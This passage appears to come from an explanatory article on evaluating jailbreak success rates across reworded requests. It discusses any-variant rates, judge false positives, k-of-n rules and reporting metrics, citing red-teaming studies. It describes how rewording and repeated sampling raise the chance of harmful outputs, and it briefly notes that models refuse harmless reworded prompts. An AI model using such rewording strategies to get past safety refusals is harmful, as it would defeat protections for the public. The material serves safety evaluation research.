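| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 5.1 (3.0 to 6.8) |

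For every model, different wordings caused failures on different requests, so testing only the wording that caused the most failures would have missed some. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the third-highest mean rate, below Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but the highest any-variant rate. It failed at least once on 27 more requests than Flash, but only about ten more than DeepSeek-V3. Its failures are spread over many requests, with few on each, whereas Flash tends to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

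Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording at temperature 0 on two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found no new failures in 370 requests. The true share of requests with new failures could still be as high as 1 percent. Repeating the same wording would probably add some failures at the higher temperatures that many services use.

The five wordings also tended to fail on the same requests. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, the any-variant rates would have been between 26 and 58 percent, about twice the actual rates.

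Zhou and colleagues then calculated what share of the failing requests a smaller test would have found, averaging over every choice of wordings. One wording finds 53 percent, two find 73, three find 85 and four find 93. The researchers suggest using about three. That number should not become a general rule, because the total includes only failures found with the five wordings tested, so five find 100 percent by definition. The fifth wording still added 7 percent of the total, so a sixth would probably have found more.

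Newer models have since replaced all five models, so the rates are dated. Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, which probably makes them fail together more often than unrelated rewordings would. The fourth, the indirect question, came from an LLM and kept the original intent least often, in 82.4 percent of cases by the judge's rating. Excluding the variants that had lost their intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-variant rate only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

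Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with 250 safe prompts. For between 6 and 18 percent of them, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one other. The any-variant rate may therefore partly reflect general inconsistency. A tester who reports only shifts from refusing harmful requests to answering them makes that inconsistency look one-sided.

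### Rewording when harm is rare

A single verdict per variant doesn't show how much the risk differs between wordings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response to each wording. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests and refused to reword four more, all related to biosecurity. Some probabilities were far too small to measure by plain sampling, so the researchers sampled from a version of the tested model that they had altered to be less safe. They then weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it.

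Rewording a request changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Phi-4, a small open model, rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent. The 19 and 28 percent figures are the highest of 25 estimates, so they show extreme shifts, not typical ones, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Ordinary sampling produced harmful responses sooner from the rewordings with the highest estimates, which supports the ranking of the rewordings.

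Even the any-variant rate over all 26 wordings would often miss such a request if each wording got only one response, because a wording with a 19 percent chance of a harmful response gets a safe one about four times out of five.

Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests in their original wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of requests when it responded once at the least random setting, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when it responded 10,000 times. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when few responses were sampled, but on more after 1,000. An any-variant rate therefore can't show which model is safer, or even roughly how safe either one is, unless the number of tries is known.

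### How judge errors add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of its responses as harmful. The measured average harm rate is then about 1 percent. But if each request has 20 variants and the judge's errors are independent, about 18 percent of requests (1 − 0.99²⁰) will have at least one false alarm and be counted as failed.

Judge errors distort averages less because missed harm offsets false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported rate as the true rate times the share of harmful responses the judge catches, plus the harmless share times the false-positive rate. With a true rate of 10 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones gives an expected reported rate of 9.9 percent. In an any-variant rate, one flagged variant fails the whole request, so missed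 harm matters less and false alarms matter much more.

Small false-positive rates could explain much of the results above. With the five wordings in Zhou and colleagues' study, a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 4.9 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for a single wording. That difference of almost 4 points is close to the gap the study found for four of its five models, but well below the 12.9-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The repeat test does not rule out this explanation, because a judge's errors can depend on the wording. With 10,000 responses per request, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of harmless requests.

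These figures assume independent errors. If a judge tends to make mistakes on the same topics, its false alarms will be concentrated in fewer requests, and the any-variant rate will rise less.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,642 responses that one judge model had marked as harmful and that people then labelled. People rated 1,437 of them as harmful, about 22 percent (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). That share comes from a deliberate mixture of attacks and models, so it does not apply to other tests. On sets balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. The paper concludes that attacks with very many attempts gain the most from false positives.

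By contrast, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than a single response, because most requests that failed had several harmful responses. Two people checked 400 flagged responses to test this. If 80 percent of a judge's harmful verdicts are right, a request with one such verdict has an 80 percent chance of being a real failure, and with three independent verdicts the chance is above 99 percent.

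The two findings are compatible. False alarms dominate when real harm is rare and each failed request has only one harmful verdict, but they matter little when several variants of the same request fail. A search that stops at its first success leaves one harmful verdict per failed request, which is the weakest possible evidence of failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several harmful verdicts per request and scaling down the reported rate by the share of verdicts that people confirm. For an any-variant rate, the version of this that takes the least work is to have a person read the flagged response from every request that failed only once.

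### Stricter rules and fuller reports

A tester can also require more than one failure. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) proposes such a rule for maths problems, with a formula for the chance that at least $t$ of $k$ randomly chosen attempts succeed. For $s$ failures among $n$ variants it is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{\min(s,k)}\frac{\binom{s}{j}\binom{n-s}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Setting $t=1$ gives the any-variant formula, and setting $t=k$ requires every variant to fail. The family with three failures among 20 variants scores 60 percent at $k=5$ and $t=1$, but only 14 percent at $t=2$. The $t=2$ rule is also far less sensitive to the judge. If the judge has a 1 percent false positive rate and each request has 20 harmless responses, the share of requests wrongly counted as failed drops from 18 to 1.7 percent. But the rule misses requests with a single real weakness.

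Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use a measure called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a prompt as successful only if all $k$ repeated evaluations give a harmful verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they tried, but did not change the ranking of the attacks.

At a judge temperature of 0 the rates did not fall, so the decline came from randomness in the judge. Repeating verdicts is useful with a random judge, but it cannot expose a mistake the judge makes every time. One comparison also used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 percentage points.

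Counting a request as failed only if every new response fails measures a different threat from the any-variant rate. The threat is someone who wants a prompt that works every time, for example to build it into a product. A prompt that works 80 percent of the time will almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but the chance that it works all ten times is 11 percent.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers to publish more than one summary. *Union Coverage* is the share of requests that fail under at least one tested setting of an attack, which is the any-variant rate when every request gets every setting. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* compares the best setting with the average one:

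$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{highest rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{highest rate}}.$$

It is 0 when all settings work equally well and close to 1 when only one of many settings works. The table shows the results for one attack with 36 settings on 100 HarmBench behaviours.

| Model | Highest rate | Mean rate | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
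| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Reporting only the 81 percent for Mistral-7B would overstate the typical setting's success rate fivefold and still miss 19 of the 100 behaviours. But the VSM and Union Coverage both depend on which settings the testers include. Adding settings that never work raises the VSM even though the model is unchanged, and most of the settings tried on Mistral-7B had success rates of 2 percent or less. Adding a setting can raise Union Coverage but never lower it. With 36 responses per request, a 1 percent false positive rate would flag 30 percent of harmless requests at least once, so Llama-3.1-8B's 43 percent needs human checking more than the other two figures do.

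The VSM also doesn't measure whether variants fail on the same requests. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it would be almost the same for GPT-4o-mini (0.35) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.32). Yet testing all five wordings adds 3.3 points to the worst wording's rate for GPT-4o-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publishing each variant's rate with the any-variant rate covers both questions.

### Choosing between the any-variant rate and an average

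The any-variant rate is the better measure when a single success is enough to cause harm and trying again is easy. If a model refuses to give instructions for a serious crime in 24 wordings and gives them in the 25th, the refusals don't stop anyone willing to make 25 attempts. The average failure rate for that request is 4 percent, which makes it look nearly safe. Testing more kinds of wording can also raise the any-variant rate but never lower it, whereas the average falls whenever a tester adds wordings that the model refuses.

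The any-variant rate is a poor measure of how much harm a model causes in ordinary use. Most people who send a harmful request don't send 25 versions of it. A model that fails on one wording in 25 produces far less harmful text than one that fails on 20, but the rate counts them the same. With enough tries, it approaches 100 percent for every model that ever fails, so it can no longer rank models or show whether a new version has improved. It also assumes that the user can recognise a useful answer, because someone who cannot tell working instructions from wrong ones gains less from repeated tries.

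Both concerns are reasons to report the fixed-$k$ rate for several values of $k$, starting at 1. The whole curve can be computed from the same verdicts, and it shows readers both the request-weighted rate and how quickly rewording raises it. Model A's curve is nearly flat after three variants, which indicates that the developer needs to repair one request. Model B's is still rising at five, which suggests a weakness spread over many requests. The same method gives the error bars at each $k$, since every family still contributes one number.

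If a single headline figure is needed, $k$ should reflect the situation the test represents. A service that suspends accounts after five refused harmful requests gives a casual user about five tries, so $k=5$ is sensible. If anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can limit the number of tries, and any fixed $k$ gives only a lower bound on what a patient user could obtain.
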